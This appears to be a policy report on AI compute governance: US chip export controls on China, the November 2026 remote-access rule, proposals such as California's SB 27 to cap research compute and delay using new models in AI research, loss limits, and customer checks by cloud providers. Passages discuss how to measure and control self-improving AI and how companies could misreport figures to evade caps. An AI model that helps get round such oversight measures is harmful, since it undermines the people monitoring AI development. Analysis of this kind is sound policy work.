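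The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the Federal Register published it. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to companies from embargoed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Press reports differ on when the rule took effect. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gave a delay of 90 days, but that delay applies only to these data centres. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

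The rule also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that somebody will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed, as Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A Malaysian operator therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same country can import without one. The US government threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. The rule formally repeals the quotas of January 2025 but, like them, treats friendly countries as possible routes to China.

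The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the aim is to match the rules on remote access to those on shipping chips. Unusually, it also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). In early December 2026, it was too soon to know how many Chinese companies had lost access.

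### How much compute China has

Researchers have estimated China's share of the world's AI compute in two main ways. One is to list the known large machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, listed 500 and found that the United States had about 75% of their computing power and China about 15%. The list covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have good reasons to keep their machines off it.

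The other way is to add up chip sales. Epoch AI estimated that the main designers had supplied more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China, making up about a third of the country's compute. That would give China about 2 million in all, or about 13% of the world total. The low and high estimates for smuggling would put China's share at about a tenth or a fifth. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would add to the computing power they can use.

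Neither method shows what share China would have had without the controls. American companies also spend far more. Alibaba announced in early 2025 that it would invest about $53 billion in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent several times that in 2025 alone. But the controls partly caused this gap. Tencent said in late 2025 that it would spend less that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. Tencent's statement is some of the best evidence that the controls have had an effect, since it comes from a buyer with money to spend.

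Estimates of China's own chip output vary widely. In June 2025 the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defending the controls before Congress, said that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The 910C has about 80% of the H100's peak speed, so these figures amount to roughly 160,000 and 480,000 H100-equivalents.

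A December 2025 comparison of Huawei with Nvidia by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations may be a better guide to the trend. McGuire used Huawei's published chip plans and outside estimates of its production to calculate that Huawei's total computing power would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Huawei's output would grow more slowly than Nvidia's. The forecast depends on SMIC's factories and the supply of memory, either of which could improve sooner than outsiders expect.

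### How far Chinese models lag

Chinese models have stayed closer to the leaders than these figures might suggest. In January 2026 Epoch AI compared models on a scale that combines many tests and found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The comparison covers only released models, so it understates the gap if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do.

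If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be about fifteen months behind. Chinese developers had far fewer chips than American ones, but their released models lagged by only about half that time on average. The Chinese developers may have used a larger share of their compute for training, or learned from published research and from the outputs of American models. The leading American models may also have taken less compute than outsiders thought, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests.

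DeepSeek's V3 shows how a developer can adapt. The company trained the model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which reduces the arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of that arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which need less memory and take less time to send. DeepSeek's engineers coped with the H800's slow connections by limiting how many servers each token could be sent to and by having the chips calculate while data was in transit.

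This required a lot of skill, but it doesn't follow that export controls made DeepSeek more inventive, because American developers also want to save money and use similar methods. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek later tried to train a successor to its R1 model on Huawei's chips, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's for training, though it still used Huawei's for inference.

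Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend chips and has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system. It also uses about four times as much electricity, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. China has plenty of electricity, so this is a bigger drawback for Huawei's sales abroad than at home.

The shortage seems to affect research and serving customers more than the largest training runs. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote an enormous amount to research on the next generation. A company short of compute can still train a good model, but it can test fewer ideas and run fewer copies of the finished model.

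### Buying time or building a competitor

Supporters of the controls argue that even a temporary shortage lengthens Toner's adaptation buffer and gives Washington something to bargain with. When the US government allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and weapons makers need. Chips were weak leverage, however, because China was using magnets in the same way.

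Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on their own. In 2022 Chinese developers had little reason to choose Huawei's chips, since Nvidia's were faster and came with software that engineers already knew. Now many developers have no choice, and each one that rewrites its software for Huawei's chips makes it easier for the next to switch. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Huang had a financial interest in the matter, but commentators without one have made the same argument. After the 2022 rule, one member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap.

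The disagreement depends partly on what China would do if it could buy American chips freely. The Chinese government set targets for chip self-sufficiency in 2015, seven years before the AI chip controls, and in 2024 it put the equivalent of $47 billion into its third national chip fund. It also discouraged purchases of the H20 after the United States had allowed them. Selling more American chips would therefore probably not persuade the government to give up its own chip industry. It might lead private companies to buy less from that industry, but only if the government let them.

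The effect of the controls also depends on how fast Chinese production grows compared with demand. Suppose China would install 2 million H100-equivalents a year without controls, and that under them it makes 300,000 in the first year and doubles its output annually. It falls 3.9 million short over the first three years, but in the fourth it makes 2.4 million and no longer needs imports, so the controls stop limiting its supply. But if the amount China would have installed also doubles every year, its own output stays at 15% of that amount. McGuire's forecast looks more like the second case, at least until 2027.

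Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory make a large difference to how quickly China can replace the chips it is denied. If the United States restricted only finished chips, Chinese factories would gain guaranteed customers and could buy the best equipment to serve them. Restricting the equipment as well limits how quickly they can respond, but it also gives China a stronger reason to develop its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which had not yet made a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first one.

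The controls have cost American and allied companies money, but less than many expected. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the H20 decision of April 2025, mostly for chips and parts it could no longer sell. Its revenue still passed $200 billion that financial year, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply. ASML made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024, as Chinese factories rushed to buy the older machines that were still allowed. Both companies could lose much more if demand elsewhere weakens or Chinese suppliers begin to compete with them in other countries.

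Based on evidence through the end of 2026, the controls have probably reduced China's compute substantially and delayed its best models by months rather than years, though nobody has separated their effect on the models from the effects of spending, talent and copying. The controls have very likely made Chinese companies more willing to pay for a separate Chinese supply chain, but it is too strong to say they created it, since China wanted one anyway.

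### Harmless research under a country-wide refusal

Alibaba's researchers developed PANDA, an AI system that looks for pancreatic cancer in ordinary CT scans, and tested it on more than 20,000 patients. Alibaba also develops some of China's most capable general models. A chip delivered to the company could be used for either purpose, so withholding it stops both. A Chinese university that wants to study how models deceive their users is also refused chips, as is a university in Sudan that wants to forecast floods.

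Withholding advanced chips from a whole country does the least harm to small scientific projects and the most to those that need the most compute. At 30% of peak speed, a single H100 could do the arithmetic for training AlphaFold in four days, and a single H20 in less than four weeks. Training Evo 2 would take 1,000 H100s about eleven weeks and the same number of H20s about seventeen months. Supplying enough chips for the largest scientific projects would inevitably also help developers who want to train a large general model.

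Some of the harm falls on people the rules do not cover. One company warned the bureau, in a comment on the 2022 rule, that small exporters would not understand it and would refuse legitimate sales to be safe. The bureau denied that the rule was that complex, but simplified the rule's calculations in 2023. It also rejected calls for long delays before new rules take effect, because Chinese buyers would use the time to stockpile chips.

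The November 2026 rule is more precise in two ways. A Chinese hospital or university can still rent several hundred H100s abroad without bringing the data centre under the new requirement, provided that the centre's other customers from embargoed countries do not use up the allowance. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because the bureau does not consider them the same kind of threat, but it has no matching exemption for medicine or climate science. A shop's recommender system may be easier to recognise than a harmless scientific model, but the exemption lets a Chinese retailer rent any number of chips for such a system, while a cancer laboratory with a large enough project depends on somebody else's licence.

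## Limiting the compute spent on making AI more capable

Export controls hold back particular countries but don't limit how fast American developers can go. By late 2026, some of those developers wanted limits on themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the leading companies to coordinate a slowdown, Wheatley reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). According to Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean guide to Anthropic's figures, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. People in the field use "pacing" to mean deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve. Its supporters fear that models will soon build their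 own successors faster than anyone can check them.

### Five places to set a limit

A production quota would limit how many AI chips factories may make. Inspectors could check it easily because few companies make the chips. But it would affect every user of AI chips, and the leading developers could probably keep adding compute the longest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. Even if chip production had stopped then, those five could have doubled their compute by outbidding everybody else for existing chips. If their compute grows fourfold a year, a doubling equals six months' growth. Epoch AI thinks these developers could hold most of the world's chips within a few years, and a quota would then constrain them sooner.

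A government could buy chips for a reserve to slow AI progress and release them to speed it up, much as some governments do with oil. A million H100s would cost $34 billion at their launch price, and such a large order would encourage chipmakers to expand their factories. Stored chips, unlike oil, also soon become outdated. A reserve seems more useful for emergencies than for slowing the industry.

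A government could also stop companies from building data centres. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes laws to protect the public. It would also bar exports of AI chips to countries without similar laws. The bill responds to worries about electricity prices and jobs as well as safety, so more people might support it than a measure aimed only at dangerous models. But the halt would also block a data centre built for hospital records if it used AI chips, and the leading developers would keep the computing power they already have.

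An international cap on training is more selective. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superhuman AI as an extreme danger, drafted an agreement in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times that. The agreement would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need almost seven years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could not reach the cap quickly with a cluster small enough to avoid monitoring. Better algorithms would let developers train more capable models under the same cap, so the draft also restricts research into them. The agreement would need at least the United States and China to join, and neither has proposed anything so strict.

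The newest idea is to cap the share of a company's compute that can go toward making AI more capable. The company keeps its chips and can use the remaining compute to serve customers or study safety. This spares a government from deciding how many chips the world needs, but requires it to find out how each company uses its chips.

### When a cap works better than a tax

Instead of capping research compute, a government could tax it and let companies decide how much to buy. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two methods in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator who knew exactly what compute was worth to companies could get the same result either way. A regulator who doesn't know can fix the amount of compute with a cap, which may cost far more than expected, or fix the cost of an extra hour with a tax, which may leave companies using far more compute than intended.

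Weitzman showed that the choice depends on two slopes. Let *b* be how quickly the harm from one more unit of compute rises as the total grows, and *c* how quickly the value of one more unit to companies falls. If *σ²* is the variance of the regulator's error about that value, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

*σ²(c − b) / 2c²*.

The cap is better if *b* is larger than *c*. For example, suppose a regulator aims for 100 units of compute, *c* is 1, and compute turns out to be worth 20 less or 20 more per unit than the regulator expected. A cap holds use at 100, while a tax leads companies to use 80 or 120. If *b* is 3, the best amount in hindsight is 95 or 105, so the tax is off by 15 and the cap by 5. The expected loss is 450 under the tax and 50 under the cap. If *b* is one third, the best amount is 85 or 115, and the expected loss is about 17 under the tax and 150 under the cap.

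AI could fit either case. If models begin to improve themselves uncontrollably above some level of research compute, harm rises steeply near that level and a cap is better. But nobody knows where the level is, and a regulator who thinks it could lie anywhere in a wide range should expect harm to rise gradually. Capabilities also accumulate from year to year, so a single month of excess compute matters little. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the same way, which is why many economists prefer carbon taxes to carbon caps.

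Developers' demand for compute is a better argument for a cap. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, and there are few signs that each additional chip is worth much less to the company than the one before. That makes *c* small, so a tax set slightly too low could lead developers to use several times as much compute as the government wanted.

### What SB 27 would do

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap companies' research compute. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Analyzing SB 27*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group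 that supports the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it.

| Subject | The bill as introduced | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Those that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and pay, and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP | Which companies qualify; Becker expects five |
| Reports | Monthly publication of models' capabilities, staff surveys and the division of compute | Cost of independent checks, which become compulsory in October 2028 |
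| Research cap | From April 2027, a maximum share of compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents | The percentage |
| Waiting period | From April 2027, a delay before a company may use a new model in its own frontier research | The length |
| Safety minimum | From July 2027, the state may require a minimum share of compute for safety | Whether the state will set one, and how high |
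| Adjustment | The Office of Emergency Services reviews the cap and the waiting period every three months | How far it will move them |
| Penalties | Fines for each violation of up to $1 million a day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is more | The percentage |

During the waiting period, a company may train the new model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. It may not use the model to automate frontier research or improve its training methods. The waiting period restarts whenever the company changes the model's weights.

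The Office of Emergency Services usually deals with wildfires and earthquakes, though it already receives AI incident reports under SB 53. SB 27 would give it much greater power. Mowshowitz reads the bill as letting the state limit how fast AI capabilities improve, and possibly how far. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, an AI-assisted summary of Becker's press release, the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

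For the first 18 months, the state would largely have to trust the companies. The research cap starts in April 2027 and compulsory verification in October 2028, and Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator has no power to audit in the meantime. Companies could still face large fines for false reports, but someone inside would probably have to reveal them. That risk may be enough to stop a board from lying outright, but it would do much less to stop a company from making every doubtful judgement in its own favour, especially since each developer may choose how to measure its operations.

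Lifland and colleagues are most concerned about the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the cap and the waiting period apply only to research with models above it. The European threshold is the same, and better algorithms will make both less effective. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or rewriting the exemption for models below the threshold. A rule without a threshold could apply to almost every model a company owns, but SB 27 would still affect only companies with very large research budgets, so the change would have little effect on small developers.

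The timetable is also very tight. The legislature starts work in earnest in January 2027, and a California law can normally take effect by that April only if two-thirds of each house votes for it as an urgent measure. Federal law could then override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, although nobody had formally introduced it.

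SB 11, from the same week as SB 27, is stricter and would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers want a temporary ban on self-improving AI and emergency plans for shutting down unsafe systems. A ban is simpler to state than a percentage, but somebody would have to decide when a model that writes most of a company's code has begun to improve itself.

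### What developers spend their compute on

Capping the share of compute spent on making AI more capable requires someone to measure that share. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own compute use. Safety research took 6% of the compute the company spent on AI research and development during the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Park. The share was 12% in research led by AI. Anthropic said it reports on compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley quotes it.

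The percentages cover only one week, so a single large training run could change them considerably. They also cover only research, not the compute used to serve customers. An outsider could check them by asking for the definitions and rerunning the company's classifier on a random sample of jobs. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with about the same access as its own risk assessors. It expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow down.

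Dean and Larsen propose a fuller system of accounts for compute. A company would first log every job on its chips, recording the GPU hours, the type of chip, who or what started the job and the data used. If an AI agent started an experiment, the log would link the experiment to that agent. For customers' jobs, the company would record whether it will later use the conversations for training. It would keep the conversations only if the customer's contract allowed this.

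The company next converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs with a mixture of AI and human judgement. Capability research includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. In Dean and Larsen's example, the accounts look like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 2% |
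| Serving customers, with no such use | 19% |
| Checking customers' use for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first two lines add up to the 66% that the proposal would cut to 20%. The example seems realistic in one respect, because other research is about 6% of all research, the same proportion Anthropic reported for safety.

The company then publishes the accounts, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of their error. It also publishes descriptions of about 30 projects that it has classed as something other than capability research, picking them at random but with larger projects more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to put the figures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, and later in financial reports, where false statements have more serious consequences.

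They do not think this basic system could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company with a cap of 20% might actually use 26%, and its research compute would fall 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. The audit would still detect most of the change, which is probably good enough for an agreement whose members mainly want to know that nobody is racing ahead.

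### How much time a cap buys

If a company reduces capability research from 66% to 20% of its compute, the compute used for that research falls by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, the compute for capability research returns to its earlier level after log 3.3 ÷ log 4 = 0.86 years, or about ten months.

The cut does not change the later growth rate. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute today.

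| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute, growing fourfold a year | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Capability research at 66% | 66 | 264 | 1,056 |
| Capability research at 20% | 20 | 80 | 320 |
| Capability research at 66%, with total compute frozen | 66 | 66 | 66 |

The compute in the second and third rows grows fourfold a year, so the company with the cap always stays ten months behind. The government would have to keep lowering the cap to slow that growth. If it halved the permitted share every year, from 20% to 10% to 5%, research compute would double each year instead of quadrupling. SB 27's quarterly reviews would allow this, but companies would no doubt object if their research share fell to 1% after a few years.

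Unlike the share cap, a freeze on total compute has no effect on the first day, but its effect grows each month. After about ten months, research compute is 3.3 times lower than it would have been, the same reduction the share cap achieves at once. After two years, it is 16 times lower.

Even a complete freeze on compute growth would not stop progress, because algorithms would keep improving. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, the combined effect is equivalent to a 24-fold increase in compute. With compute frozen, only the sixfold gain remains. Because these gains multiply, we compare them using logarithms. Log 6 ÷ log 24 is 0.56, so progress would continue at 56% of its previous rate, and an advance that used to take a year would take about 21 months.

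### Do better algorithms need more compute?

The 56% figure holds only if researchers would find better methods just as quickly without more chips. If the freeze also slowed efficiency gains from sixfold a year to about 2.4-fold, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, overall progress would continue at only 28% of its original rate, and a year's progress would take more than three and a half years.

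Many past improvements in AI seem to have needed little compute. In a 2025 paper, Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Barnett concluded that about half could have been developed under very strict limits, such as a cluster of eight H100 chips. Among the improvements that took a lot of compute, however, the amount needed doubled every year. Counting only methods that were adopted also understates the compute that research takes, because laboratories spend compute on many ideas that fail.

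Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on researchers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Zero means extra researchers are useless without extra compute, and a number above one means they can replace it fairly well. A simple model gave about 2.6. When Whitfill and Wu assumed instead that researchers must test ideas at close to the size of the leading models, the estimate fell to about zero. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between the two estimates. The second assumption fits Davidson's point that many methods work best at large scale, but researchers can often learn a lot from a series of small runs.

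When researchers are human, a cap on compute limits their experiments but not their thinking. AI agents need chips to run, so as they take over the work, the same cap also limits the supply of researchers. According to Park, Claude led 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully on its own. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's busiest internal platform.

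METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's research compute was growing quickly at the same time, and Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to that growth, so outsiders cannot separate the two causes with confidence. A cap on research compute could address either cause, because it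 limits both experiments and AI agents.

A waiting period restricts the agents more directly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company builds one generation of models in eight months, and that each generation lets it build the next in half the time. The first four generations take 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 months, and the next eight take less than one month in total. If the company must wait three months before using each new generation in its research, those eight generations take at least two years. This example exaggerates the benefit, because researchers would keep using older models while they waited. But it shows why Lifland and colleagues want both measures, since the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period matters most if models start to speed up their own development.

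### Limits on pretraining loss

A compute cap alone cannot keep up with algorithmic progress, so some developers would rather limit a measured property of the model. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. In Kaplan's summary, each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

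Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers often convert it into perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and is lower for better models. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

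A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on compute, because developers can't get around it by training more efficiently. A developer that finds a method six times as efficient reaches the loss limit with a sixth of the compute, but still has to stop there. Under a compute cap, the same developer could train a much better model. Pachocki is worried about this kind of discovery. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that AI might soon produce "a slew of big advancements" in pretraining without automating the whole research process.

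Kaplan shared Anthropic's own losses in reply, but objects to relying on loss for three reasons. Loss hardly reflects the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning. A company can make its reported loss look worse without weakening the model it later builds. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Mowshowitz shares all three concerns and worries most about companies manipulating their reported loss.

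Developers could make their losses comparable by testing all their models on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character. But nobody knows the lowest possible loss or which level would be dangerous, so the first limits would be partly guesses.

A cap on research compute would make up for one of these weaknesses because it would count reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It would also be easier to check during research, before there is a finished model to test. The loss limit would catch a breakthrough that needed too few chips to reach the cap. A company could not easily satisfy both limits by moving work from one stage of training to another.

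### Perverse incentives, foreign rivals and lost benefits

A cap on the share of compute used for research rewards companies for having more compute for other uses. Under a 20% limit, a developer needs four more chips for other uses for each chip it adds to research. This favours companies with many customers, and a laboratory with no product would have to leave most of its chips idle. Some people who want to slow AI dislike this feature. According to Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about fractional caps. A cap on the absolute amount would avoid the problem, but it would either preserve today's ranking of companies or make the state decide how much compute each deserves.

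The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed requiring companies to release a model publicly before they use it in their own AI research. This would keep them from getting far ahead of what the public can see, but they might release a dangerous model early to start using it. Mowshowitz considers the incentives too perverse. SB 27's waiting period does not depend on release, so it creates less pressure of that kind. But it lets smaller companies use a new model for AI research before its own developer is allowed to.

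Foreign competition is a bigger problem. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, which is less than the ten-month delay the 20% cap would cause. If Chinese developers kept the same pace, they could take the lead. They would probably slow down somewhat because they would have less new American work to learn from, but it would be unwise to rely on that to preserve the American lead.

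Supporters mostly reply that a domestic cap is a first step. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 could gain "quite optimistically, a year or so", which governments could use to negotiate federal and international limits. A country that already knows how to measure its companies' research compute could also more credibly offer mutual inspections. If the negotiations failed, the country would have to choose between lifting the cap and falling behind. SB 27 at least allows the state to loosen the limits every three months.

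A slowdown also delays any benefits of later models. If those models would add 1% to a world economy of about $120 trillion a year, a ten-month delay would cost $1 trillion. If an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the delay pays for itself only if it lowers the probability of one by at least a percentage point. How much it lowers that probability depends on how developers and governments use the time.

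The share cap has a smaller downside than a freeze in this respect, because companies can keep buying chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute used to serve customers grows from about a fifth to 51%, so hospitals, schools and businesses could use more than twice as much of the AI that already exists. That would help a doctor who needs a scan read today, but not a patient whose disease only a better model could help to cure.

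## Enforcing rules through chip sellers and compute providers

A cap on research compute depends on figures that developers produce about themselves. But the companies that sell or rent chips to developers keep their own records. Governments already use intermediaries to fight money laundering. Banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, because a state can supervise a few thousand banks much more easily than every account holder.

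AI compute passes through fewer companies than money does. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have over 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure. Nvidia sells some chips directly to large customers and others through distributors or server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names only three major distributors: TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. But these distributors mostly supply small resellers around the world, which are much harder to supervise.

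Chip sellers and compute providers can also act outside their government's jurisdiction. An American cloud company can cut off a customer in another country within minutes, even though American police have no authority there.

### From the first order to the courtroom

Suppose a company founded two months ago asks a cloud provider for 5,000 H100s for 60 days, which would cost about $13 million at $1.80 an hour for each chip. Before renting out the chips, the provider should find out the customer's name and address, where the money comes from and who ultimately owns the company. Ownership is the hardest to establish, because the customer may belong to a company that cannot legally buy the chips. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches corporate filings for such links. The software is useful before a sale but cannot monitor what happens afterwards.

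The provider then compares the order with the customer's stated business. A new furniture shop that wants $13 million of AI computing should have to explain why. If the explanation is poor, the provider reports the customer to the regulator, who may have received similar reports from other providers about the same owner. The regulator can make further access conditional on a licence or an outside audit. If the customer refuses or has lied, the provider suspends the account. Prosecution is the last step, and prosecutors need the records the provider has kept.

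Identity checks and reports place a small burden on each customer, but they affect many innocent people. American banks filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, partly because a bank can be fined for missing a suspicious payment but not for reporting a harmless one. Cloud companies under similar rules would probably report too much as well. Suspending an account does more damage, since the same account might hold a hospital's records, so it is better to stop only the suspicious job when the provider can separate it from the rest of the account's work.

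### What a provider can see

A compute provider knows which chips a customer uses and for how long, and it can often measure how busy they are, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that such information can reveal the type of work as well as the amount of compute. Training a large model, for example, keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy and regular traffic between them. When chips run a model for the public, their load usually rises and falls with the time of day.

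A provider cannot calculate training compute from the bill alone. If the 5,000 H100s in the example ran at 30% of peak speed for 60 days, they would perform 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. At 40%, they would perform 1.03 × 10^25, just above it. Even with an exact count, the provider might not know whether the customer trained one model or twenty. It also cannot tell from power use and network traffic whether a biological model is for designing vaccines or toxins. If a customer divides the work among several providers, each sees only part of it, so a regulator would have to combine their reports to see the whole.

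A provider's own records can be enough to justify suspending services to a customer. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft examined its accounts and internal messages, but not the customer's data, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. It examined these records only after journalists had told it what to look for.

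### Rules for compute providers

The United States has tried several ways to make providers identify or report customers.

| Measure | What it involves | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks | President Trump revoked the order behind the training reports in January 2025 |
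| Commerce Department proposal, September 2024 | Developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners report very large clusters, every quarter | Based on the same revoked order |
| Remote Access Security Act | The government may require licences for remote use of controlled chips, as it does for shipments | Passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act | Cloud companies may report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department | Introduced in June 2026 |
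| Remote-access rule | Suppliers and data centres need a licence if companies from embargoed countries will get a large amount of computing power | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The identity checks proposed in January 2024 were based on an older order that Trump signed in January 2021, so the revocation left their legal basis in place. The November 2026 rule brings back similar checks for data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The exemption for recommender systems is also conditional on reporting and customer checks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

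The rule covers overseas data centres, so it does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. The Cloud Security Act deals with rentals from American providers, but IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the reporting as voluntary. Voluntary reporting would help a provider that wants to report a customer but worries about being sued, though it would do little about a provider that prefers not to check what its customers are doing.

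Other governments have put few AI duties on compute providers. The EU AI Act regulates companies that develop, sell or use AI systems, and does not require a company that only rents out chips to identify its customers. China requires many online services to verify users' real names, mainly to control what people do online. Malaysia has focused on chip shipments, and since July 2025 has required a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone who exports American AI chips from the country or ships them through it.

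### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. In an earlier study for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of 140,000. They drew partly on press reports about individual smuggling networks.

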